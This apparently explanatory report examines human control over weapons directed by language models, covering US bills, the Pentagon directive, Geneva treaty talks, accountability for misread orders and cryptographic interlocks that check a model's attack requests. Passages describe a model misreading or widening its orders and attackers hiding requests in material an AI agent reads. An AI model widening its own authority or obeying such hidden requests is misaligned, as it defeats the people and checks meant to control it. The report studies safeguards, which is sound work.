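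A company that kept a remote switch for its own model would break the rule, even if the switch were purely a safety device. The military may still fit its own lock and give an officer the key. It is less clear whether a company breaks the rule by training refusals into its model. They could count as an ordinary property of the product, which the buyer can test for beforehand, or as a way of preventing its use.

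Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth a week later that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The questions he wanted answered by June 26 included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December, the 2023 directive was still the only public standard. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, and the law requires a briefing for the defense committees on changes to the directive but does not require public disclosure.

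### What the bills in Congress would change

A directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, whereas a law would bind it until Congress changed the law. The most likely route to such a law is the annual defense authorization bill. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a fiscal 2027 version with rules on autonomous weapons that largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted the rules into the draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

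Senator Adam Schiff proposed more detailed rules in a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act).

| Subject | Senate committee text | HALO Act | Barrier or procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander has ultimate discretion, judgment and control | Procedure |
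| Supervision | Operators can supervise the system and get enough data to monitor it | Operators get prompt feedback, including on the quality of the data the system relies on | Technical feature, but not a barrier |
| Stopping an attack | Ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Operators can terminate and disable every function | Technical control, which could be software |
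| Scope of an approval | Makes the Pentagon's existing review a legal requirement | Limits on actions, targets, area and period, which the system may not widen by itself | Procedure in the first, technical barrier in the second |
| Records | Target selection data and logic | The same, plus what the operators did | Technical feature, but not a barrier |
| Nuclear weapons | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate | No removing a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use | Legal prohibition |

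None of these provisions requires a hard interlock. The Senate committee's provision on manual fail-safes comes closest. A keyed switch like the one on Aegis warships would presumably satisfy it, but so might a menu option that returns control to an operator. A fail-safe that lets an operator take control also doesn't necessarily keep the weapon inert until someone releases it.

The Senate text does not detail what human judgment would look like (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), so its main standard remains as vague as before. Its new phrase, "ultimate human responsibility," makes it harder for a commander to blame the software afterward, but a person can be responsible for an attack that he barely considered. The text would also set up a repository for failures and near misses, which could prove more useful than the new phrase because investigators could spot a fault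 that recurs across units before it kills anyone.

The HALO Act is more exact about scope. In the midnight example, it would forbid the software from redrawing its search area when a launcher drives behind a hill, unless a human explicitly authorized the change. Its requirement for feedback on data quality is also relevant to Minab, where some staff seem to have assumed that Maven would flag old information. Under the act's testing rules, tests "may" check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, but these checks are not required.

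Under the act, the designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general hundreds of miles away who never sees the target. One commander can also be accountable for a whole "class of engagements", so the act doesn't require a decision on each strike.

The other is the rule for lost communications. It resembles the one from 2012 but also covers autonomous weapons. An armed drone that loses contact could not select and attack targets, or general classes of targets, "that have not been previously selected" by an authorized operator. If the commander had chosen three launchers, the drone could not attack a fourth. But the mention of classes suggests that an operator is allowed to select a class in advance. If the commander had chosen "launchers", a drone out of contact could perhaps attack any launcher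 it found. Schiff's staff may not have intended that, and deleting a few words would remove the doubt.

The act has no equivalent of the directive's urgent-need waiver. It would require the Pentagon to stop using any system it could not certify as compliant. It exempts some defenses against incoming fire when a person has no time to authorize each shot, but only if death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. An officer defending a base beside a town might not meet that condition.

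Both texts still depend on what counts as a weapon system. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), avoids the problem by covering AI that supports lethal targeting directly, including software that combines intelligence or recommends targets. An under secretary or the vice chairman would have to approve such software in writing before operational use, and approval would require testing, a legal review, logs and procedures for overriding the system. Of the texts discussed here, the bill applies most clearly to a language model that nominates targets, but its safeguards, like the others', are mostly procedures.

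The House bill would mandate updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. It relies on the Pentagon to write the rules, so its effect would depend on what the Pentagon writes.

MeriTalk reports that the committees approved their versions 44–12 in the House and 18–9 in the Senate, and formally sent both to their full chambers on June 15. Both chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it. The fiscal 2027 bill had apparently not become law by November 30, because the Pentagon's memo of that date on the planned drone command still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not authorize the command. The HALO Act went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on June 8. Any of these bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early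 January 2027.

### Does the Pentagon follow its own rules?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects on October 14, 2026. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. The GAO surveyed one official for each project, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

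Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. That figure is ambiguous because a careful team should find risks, and a team that reports none may not have looked for them.

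The GAO measured these projects against a 2021 memo, not Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not binding. The directive separately requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles, and the memo's principles developed from those, so the answers are indirect evidence about compliance with the directive. The sample is also small. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and even if the GAO had picked its ten at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

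*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office promoting responsible AI across the department had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. It recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office in charge of oversight. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22.

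The directive relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to set standards for realistic tests and to judge whether major weapons have met them. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. He expected this to save $300 million a year and make the forces more efficient. Staffing later partly recovered. The Senate committee's text would have the office check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

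Another check is already law. The 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to build a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and apply it to its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. A language model that forty officers use to direct armed drones would fall below that threshold.

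## What do international law and the Geneva talks require?

International law has no rule specifically about autonomous weapons or about orders given to a language model. Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they again put off a decision to negotiate a treaty. For now, an officer who sends out a drone swarm has to follow the same law of war that applies to other weapons.

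### The law that already governs an attack

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, which governments added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits them from attacking if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

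The commander's midnight order looks lawful when she gives it. A rocket launcher is a military objective, and she told the system to stay clear of the village. But proportionality depends on who is near the launcher when the warhead explodes. If a family's car is close behind it by then, her earlier judgment no longer fits the facts. The law imposes duties on people, so the drone has no duty to reconsider the attack, and the commander can't reconsider it if she doesn't know about the car. She therefore has to set limits tight enough to keep the attack lawful all night, or arrange for somebody to check later.

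A hard interlock is one way to provide that check. The law doesn't require one, because "feasible" means only what is practicable in the circumstances. But adding an interlock changes what is practicable. An officer who controls the release and has a live picture can easily stop the attack, so a court could reasonably blame the officer for not looking.

Article 36 of the protocol also requires its parties to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. Lawyers can review a shell by its known effects, but they could test a language model on only a sample of the orders it might receive, and their conclusion might not hold for the supplier's next version.

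### From a 2013 proposal to a draft text

In April 2013, a British campaign group named Article 36 after that provision proposed a legal requirement that every individual attack be under meaningful human control. Because of the word "individual", a general policy of keeping people involved would not satisfy the requirement. But it's unclear what counts as one attack. The midnight order could be read as authorizing one attack on a group of launchers or several separate attacks before dawn.

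Governments took up the subject the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group's history.

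Under the group's eleven guiding principles, from 2019, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles call for "human-machine interaction", in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life, that ensures compliance with the law, but they don't require meaningful human control. Conversing with a language model and turning a key are both forms of human-machine interaction.

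In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the work and kept revising a "rolling text". Supporters of a treaty also used the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority but can't bind states on this subject. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging governments to finish the elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution the following month.

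### What the draft asks of people

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. It recommends several ways to achieve this:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
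- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the system without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralizes itself

The third measure resembles the HALO Act's rule against software widening its own limits, but covers only significant changes. An interlock could help with the last measure only if it still worked after launch.

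At the group's final session, from August 31 to September 4, 2026, the phrase became "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of September 5, but the official date is September 4 because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock".

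The definition of an autonomous weapon matters as much as the standard, because it determines which systems the standard covers. Article 36 (2025) warned that the phrase "integrated combination" might suggest a single physical unit, although a system's functions can be spread out. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair then added "functionally" before the phrase. With that word, the definition more easily covers a system in which a language model in a distant data center picks a drone's targets.

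Before the report's adoption, the chair also explained how the group understood its definition. The definition depends on what a system can do, and the group considered and rejected wording based on the system's purpose. A specific group of targets means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system picks out the individual objects, the system counts as autonomous.

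For the midnight order, this definition draws almost the same line as the Pentagon's directive. The two definitions differ for software that can do more than its makers intend. Suppose a company builds an orchestrator for numbered targets, but the software would also carry out an order to strike any launcher that moves. The directive classifies a weapon by its intended use, so the system could count as semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the Geneva definition.

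Later drafts omit two passages that would have been especially relevant to language models. One, in a July 2024 draft, also treated a weapon as autonomous if it needed "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) supported this as a way to close loopholes. An officer who approves every proposal shown on a screen might be giving only nominal input, but the passage had been removed by December 2025.

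The other passage required a weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of similar wording. The July draft restored a version of it, and the chair tried to save it by adding clarifications. He explained that some delegations did not regard the words as agreed terms in the law of war, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The final report contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

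The deletion is defensible because the law requires attackers to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects but has never required anyone to explain how a gunner's brain turned an order into an aim point. Still, a language model's output is so hard to trace that conversational approval could hardly have satisfied a treaty containing the deleted words, at least where the model helped choose the target.

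### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of them were among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), or about 55% of the parties. The supporting states hoped to obtain a negotiating mandate at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November.

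Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal's wording changed during the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol" and then "an instrument". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

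The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. States will decide only afterward whether to make it legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

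The Swiss are partly right, since the group can now draft a whole instrument rather than a list of elements. But the governments that prevented negotiations can also block agreement on that instrument. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of both treaties, so a similar one on autonomous weapons might not cover the armies most likely to use these weapons in large numbers.

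### What the main groups want

The states seeking a treaty want more than a restatement of existing law, which they say did not anticipate automated decisions about targets. At the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Many supporters favor a "two-tier" approach that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST.

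The United States prefers voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it argued that the central aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that automation can sometimes do this better than manual control. This position is the most favorable to plain-language command, which may convey a commander's intention more fully than a menu. It also gives a clear reason to reject a model that misreads orders.

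Russia argues that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defense interests. It accepts that humans should keep control but has long insisted that each state should decide how.

China has called for a ban, but on a very narrowly defined class of weapons. Its 2022 working paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point, nobody can terminate the attack, their effects are indiscriminate, and they evolve through learning beyond what people expect. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, a working stop button is enough to exempt a weapon. The drones waiting over the launchers would be exempt as long as somebody could recall them.

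In 2023, India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It considers a binding treaty premature and wants the CCW to remain the forum. It has also warned against rules that would widen the technological gap between countries.

The ICRC wants new binding rules with two limits that the draft lacks. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk serious violations, such as attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The paper also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. These stay military, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds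 it. The commander's launchers would qualify as targets under this limit, but a building that soldiers once used would not, which would reduce the risk from an outdated record like the one in the Minab strike.

None of these groups appears to have taken a public position in Geneva on language models or spoken orders. The rolling text and the ICRC's paper mention neither. The omission is partly deliberate, since delegates want rules that outlast any one technology. But it leaves open whether a person who speaks to a model has "intervened" in selecting a target when the model chooses the coordinates.

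### Testing for control

Work from outside the negotiations makes the standard easier to test. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and colleagues at SIPRI and the ICRC, proposes three kinds of control. The military can limit what the weapon does, including its targets, area and running time. It can control the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. It can also arrange for people to supervise the weapon and intervene.

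Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, took a more abstract approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

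| Condition | Conversational approval | Hard interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Can express almost any limit, but the model may misread or drop it | Blocks every attack until release; a simple lock has no information about targets or areas |
| Control of the environment | The commander can name places to avoid, but her words don't keep civilians out of the others | Doesn't check for civilians, though the officer can look before releasing it |
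| Supervision and intervention | Allows questions and new orders, if someone is awake and the link works | Forces one human action, but may offer no way to stop the weapon afterward |
| Tracking reasons | Can convey the purpose of an attack | Responds only to the right code |
| Tracing to a person | Records who gave the order, who may not understand the model | Identifies a release, by someone who may not understand the attack |

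Conversational approval does best on tracking. If the commander says she is worried about a bridge, a capable model could infer that a launcher driving away from the bridge no longer matters. Older fire-control software cannot represent such a reason. But tracking requires the system to act on the reason when the facts change, not just record it in a transcript. If the model translates the order at midnight into a rule about movement, and simple image recognition on the drone applies that rule at three, the drone is no longer acting on her concern about the bridge.

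The lock can't track reasons, but it brings in a person who can. How much this helps depends on what that person sees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that having a human in the loop is not sufficient for meaningful control. An officer who releases drones whenever a light turns green is in the loop but lacks such control. On their account, a very autonomous weapon could be under meaningful control without a person acting just before it fires, if it reliably followed its users' reasons in a setting they understood well. Campaigners would find that conclusion hard to accept, and it makes the tracking condition very difficult to verify before a war.

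The two methods also share a weakness under these conditions. An officer can speak clearly to the model and a second officer can release the lock without either understanding how the model translates a reference to a village into a boundary. The tracing condition requires somebody to understand this, possibly an engineer or the official who accepted the system, and adding another approval doesn't help if nobody does.

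### Control or command?

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase "meaningful human control" was popular partly because states had not agreed on what it meant. Horowitz and Scharre argued in a 2015 primer that if control means knowing exactly what a weapon will hit, many past weapons would fail the test, including the unguided bombs of the Second World War. They added that a new standard could end up stricter for precise weapons than for crude ones.

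Human Rights Watch replies that the content of the standard matters more than the term. The law of war already relies on open-ended words like "feasible" and "excessive", and military lawyers apply them every day using examples and past cases. Several of the draft's measures are concrete. For example, an engineer can test whether software can extend its own mission without a human. Testing whether judgment was "context-appropriate" is much harder, so the vagueness objection is stronger against the headline phrase than against the detailed measures.

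Other critics would replace "control" with "command", because commanders have never controlled every shot. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they want if they become unable to speak. Before a mission, commanders would decide in detail what the machines may do and accept responsibility for actions that later happen too fast, or over too long a period, for a person to follow. The captain of an Aegis warship already does something similar by approving the criteria for automatic fire.

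The midnight order is an informal directive of this kind, but Devitt's argument for "meaningful human command" supports detailed orders with agreed terms much more than it supports conversational approval in a single sentence. Her proposal depends on slow, careful deliberation beforehand, and much of the appeal of plain speech is that it skips this. Doctors and relatives can also interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, whereas the drones would have only the model, or the rule it wrote.

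The word "command" can also mislead. A commander can leave details to a lieutenant because the lieutenant has legal duties of his own and can refuse an unlawful order. For a weapon with no such person inside it, "control" seems the safer word. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council three days after the review conference that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

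### Who answers for a misread order?

Suppose the model draws the village's boundary in the wrong place and a drone kills people in their homes. The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do and cannot avoid this by blaming software. Victims would still have to show that the state broke the law, and it might not have if the staff took every feasible precaution and the mistake was honest.

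A war-crimes case against the commander would probably fail. The most serious charges require intent, or in some courts recklessness. In the *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that a reckless attack on civilians could be enough but a negligent one could not. This commander told the system to stay clear of the village. The case would be stronger if she had seen the model misplace boundaries in three exercises and used it anyway.

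Courts also judge commanders by what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway during a retreat. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind, and the judges asked whether his decision was reasonable given the information he had. A commander could similarly argue that she relied in good faith on a model that the Pentagon had tested and approved. Her argument would be weaker if a map on her screen showed the boundary in the wrong place and she didn't look at it.

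Command responsibility, a separate doctrine, makes commanders liable when they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It applies poorly to a language model because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a model can't do. Some critics call the result a responsibility gap. One reply is that the doctrine was never meant to be the right one for a weapon. If a lieutenant misreads an order, a court can judge his conduct separately from his commander's. It can't judge a model that way, so it would ask whether the people who chose, tested and used the model took proper precautions.

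Military discipline has a lower threshold, since American military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it results only from neglect. The Air Force dealt with Schmidt this way after Tarnak Farm. The most likely penalty after a misread order is therefore a reprimand for whoever skipped a check. The supplier may be harder to hold liable, because in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the US Supreme Court shielded contractors whose equipment met the government's reasonably precise specifications, if they had warned the government of dangers known to them but not to it.

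Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for states, which can owe compensation even when no individual controlled the outcome. It is more persuasive for individuals, because it would be unfair to punish a commander for an error she could not have noticed or prevented.

### What a transcript or a lock's record would prove

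A transcript would be excellent evidence of what the commander said. Investigators had no such evidence for the spoken description at Kunduz. If they also had the tool calls, investigators could see whether the commander had named the wrong village or the model had misplaced the right one. The transcript would not establish what she understood by "stay clear". If the model later explained why it drew the line where it did, the explanation would be more generated text, not a record of the cause.

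The lock's record would be narrower. It might prove that someone with the code released the second drone at 3:07, which would rule out a launch by the software alone. It would not prove what that person believed they were releasing or, if several officers knew the code, which of them entered it. Either record is useful only if investigators can be confident that nobody has altered it.

A record of who released the lock could also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The record would show the officer releasing the lock just before the explosion, although he hadn't drawn the boundary, chosen the model or written the order.

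Investigators would therefore need a record of what his screen showed. If it showed the drone's target among the houses and he had time to look, he bears much of the responsibility. If it showed only that the drone was ready, they should investigate the people who designed the screen and those who accepted it for use.

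## What can an interlock check on an AI-directed weapon?

Besides checking a code, an interlock could compare each attack with limits that an officer has approved. There is no public evidence that any military has put such an interlock on a weapon that takes its orders through a language model, but published designs describe most of the parts.

### A lock that checks the scope

A scope lock of this kind starts from a fixed written statement instead of a conversation. The language model can help draft the statement by sorting the commander's words into fields for the targets, area, period and number of weapons. The text then stays unchanged, and an officer reads and signs it.

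The officer carries a secret key, a very long number stored on something like a bank card. The card combines this key with the statement to produce a code, which is the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this card produced that code from exactly this text. If the planning software later changes "three drones" to "four", the check fails. The officer needs to read the statement on the signing device's own screen, because software that controlled the screen could show him one statement and have him sign another.

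The other half of the lock is a small device on the weapon's arming circuit that blocks the current until its checks succeed. It has a list of public keys, a clock, a counter and its own way of finding its position, but no language model. When the drone's software sends a request to arm the warhead, the device checks the statement's signature and compares the statement with its own readings. If the statement has expired, the device keeps the warhead locked.

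*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), which covers AI agents in general, gives the rule behind such designs. No agent may issue, renew or extend its own permission, and a "deterministic and non-cognitive" checkpoint must verify each permission before anything happens. "Non-cognitive" here means applying fixed rules without interpreting anything.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing a scope lock for armed forces. In its design, a planner writes a mission plan in the usual military format and pairs its paragraphs with fixed rules. An officer signs the plan by approving it, and a chip in the drone checks each manoeuvre against the rules, with or without a radio link. The paper's example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Blycha and colleagues are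 running simulations to compare their system with existing controls but have not published results.

### The midnight order as a signed statement

Someone has to settle the ambiguities in the commander's midnight order before an officer can sign it, and even then the interlock can use only part of the order.

| Words in the order | Field in the signed statement | What the device can do |
|---|---|---|
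| "Strike" | Drones 1, 2 and 3, one warhead each | Stay locked on every other drone |
| "the launchers" | Three numbered launchers, each with a position | Check the aim point, but not what is standing there |
| "north of the river" | A boundary on the map | Refuse an aim point outside it |
| "if they move" | No field that the device can check by itself | Accept a report from the camera software, or ignore the condition |
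| "before dawn" | Expires at 05:12 | Stay locked after that time |
| "stay clear of the village" | No aim point within 300 metres of the last house | Enforce the line, but not the reason for it |

An interlock can check an authorization's limits on place, time and number fairly well. It can check "launchers" only as a set of positions, so it would release a warhead over a decoy, or over a tractor parked in the same spot.

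"If they move" is the hardest condition to express, because a launcher that moves also leaves its approved position. Suppose the statement allows an aim point within 50 metres of each launcher. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour leaves that circle in about five seconds. If the nearest drone is three minutes away, the circle needs a radius of two kilometres to be sure of including the launcher, which makes its area 1,600 times as large. A circle that size could easily contain a farm and a stretch of public road.

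The commander could accept the large circles. She could also let the drone's camera software report the movement and the launcher's new position, but then the lock would depend on some of the software it is supposed to check. The safest choice is to require a second signature when a launcher moves, with a small circle around its new position. Someone would have to be awake at three in the morning to sign, and the launcher might escape before they do.

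### What the device can verify

Every answer the device gives depends on a key, a clock, a position or a count, and each of these can be wrong.

| Question | Check | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the attack? | The signature matches a key on the list | Someone has stolen or borrowed the officer's card |
| Is the approval still valid? | The device's clock | The clock is wrong |
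| Where will the weapon strike? | The weapon's position and aim point | An enemy sends false navigation signals |
| How many weapons may strike? | A counter | Drones out of contact can't share a count |
| Is this the software that the military reviewed? | A digital fingerprint of the program | The reviewed version was itself faulty |

The strike count is easy to get wrong in a swarm. If ten drones each hold a statement that allows "up to three strikes" and they can't communicate, they could carry out thirty in total. Issuing each permission to one numbered drone avoids this. The fingerprint check comes from Blycha and colleagues, whose system can withdraw a drone's authority if its model changes without approval. This would be useful to a military that replaces its models as often as the Pentagon does.

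An interlock cannot establish from a clock or a navigation receiver that a building is a school. It could store the no-strike list and refuse any aim point on it, but this would only check whether the location is listed, not what the building is. It also cannot judge proportionality. Blycha and colleagues leave these judgments to the commander and the legal officer, whom software may inform but not replace. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes signed licences for the chips that run AI, makes a similar division. A chip can check a signature, a budget and an expiry date without a network, but it cannot decide whether harm occurred, which the paper calls "the part hardware cannot produce."

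Two strikes on protected buildings show that a scope lock can block fire outside the authorized area but cannot detect errors in the records behind the authorization. At Kunduz, a lock limiting the gunship's fire to within 150 metres of the coordinates the controller passed would have blocked the strike on the hospital, about 400 metres away. The ground team could still have signed a new statement authorizing fire on the building the crew described, but somebody would have had to enter its position. At Minab, any statement based on the military's own records would have covered the school's position, so the lock would have allowed the strike.

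An interlock can't check intent. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, studied devices that protect secret keys and let AI agents request signatures. The hardware can't distinguish a request that reflects the operator's wishes from one that an attacker has hidden in material the agent read. They propose comparing each request with what the operator committed to in advance, and asking a person whenever there was no such commitment. They found that this protection weakens as the operator commits to less. For a weapon, this favors authorizing attacks on specific, numbered launchers over authorizing attacks on "any launcher that turns up".

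### An invented case with 1,000 requests

The numbers in this example are invented because no military has published real ones. Suppose a model sends 1,000 attack requests during a campaign. Twenty fall outside the scope an officer approved, such as a strike across the river. Another 20 are within the scope but wrong, such as a strike on a launcher with a family's car beside it. The other 960 are sound.

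One safeguard is a conversational check, in which the model explains each request and an officer questions it. Suppose the check catches 90% of both kinds of bad request when the officer has time, and 50% when he is in a hurry. The other is a perfect scope lock.

| Safeguard | Bad strikes with time to check | Bad strikes in haste |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational check alone | 4 (2 outside the scope, 2 inside) | 20 (10 outside, 10 inside) |
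| Scope lock alone | 20 (all inside) | 20 (all inside) |
| Both | 2 (both inside) | 10 (all inside) |

When the officer has time, the lock alone allows five times as many bad strikes as the conversation alone, so the conversation is the better choice if only one can be used. Adding the lock to the conversation halves the number of bad strikes whether or not he is rushed. Because he is less reliable when rushed, the lock prevents ten bad strikes then, compared with two when he has time.

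These results generously assume that the lock never fails and that the officer drew the scope correctly. They also depend heavily on how many of the bad requests fall inside the scope. If 38 of the 40 did, the conversation alone would still leave four bad strikes on average, and adding the lock would reduce that only to 3.8. The case also ignores good strikes that the safeguards stop by mistake. If the officer wrongly rejected 5% of the sound requests, he would block 48 good strikes, and some of those targets might go on to kill his own troops.

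The most doubtful assumption is that the officer checks just as carefully when he knows the lock will also check the strike. If he relaxed and caught 80% instead of 90%, the two safeguards together would leave four bad strikes, the same as the careful conversation alone. Below 80%, adding the lock would increase the number of bad strikes. Something similar reportedly happened in the Iran war, where some staff relied on Maven for checks it did not make.

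### Keeping authority outside the model

Several proposals would separate the model from the decision without specifying a lock. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that a model produce structured recommendations but not commands that another program can execute. A state-owned layer would check the recommendations against its own rules, and only an authorized person could turn them into action. They call this "non-self-execution". *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) puts a similar layer between a robot's software and its movements.

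Wei and Shu wrote in response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and were largely concerned that a supplier might restrict or withdraw its model. If the military owns the approval step, it can change models without changing who may authorize an attack. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments to support it. If the authorization layer is ordinary software, someone with enough access could reconfigure it.

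Solomon's Stanford policy memo, *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, would require a designated human official to approve any model output before the military used it to apply force or choose targets. For strategic or crisis planning, that official would have to be at least a lieutenant colonel, a Navy commander or a civilian equivalent. A log would record the prompt, the output and a brief justification, and an oversight committee would keep records for at least five years. The approver would bear legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome. These rules would make it much easier to find out who approved a strike, but a tired official could still approve a bad target and write a brief justification for it.

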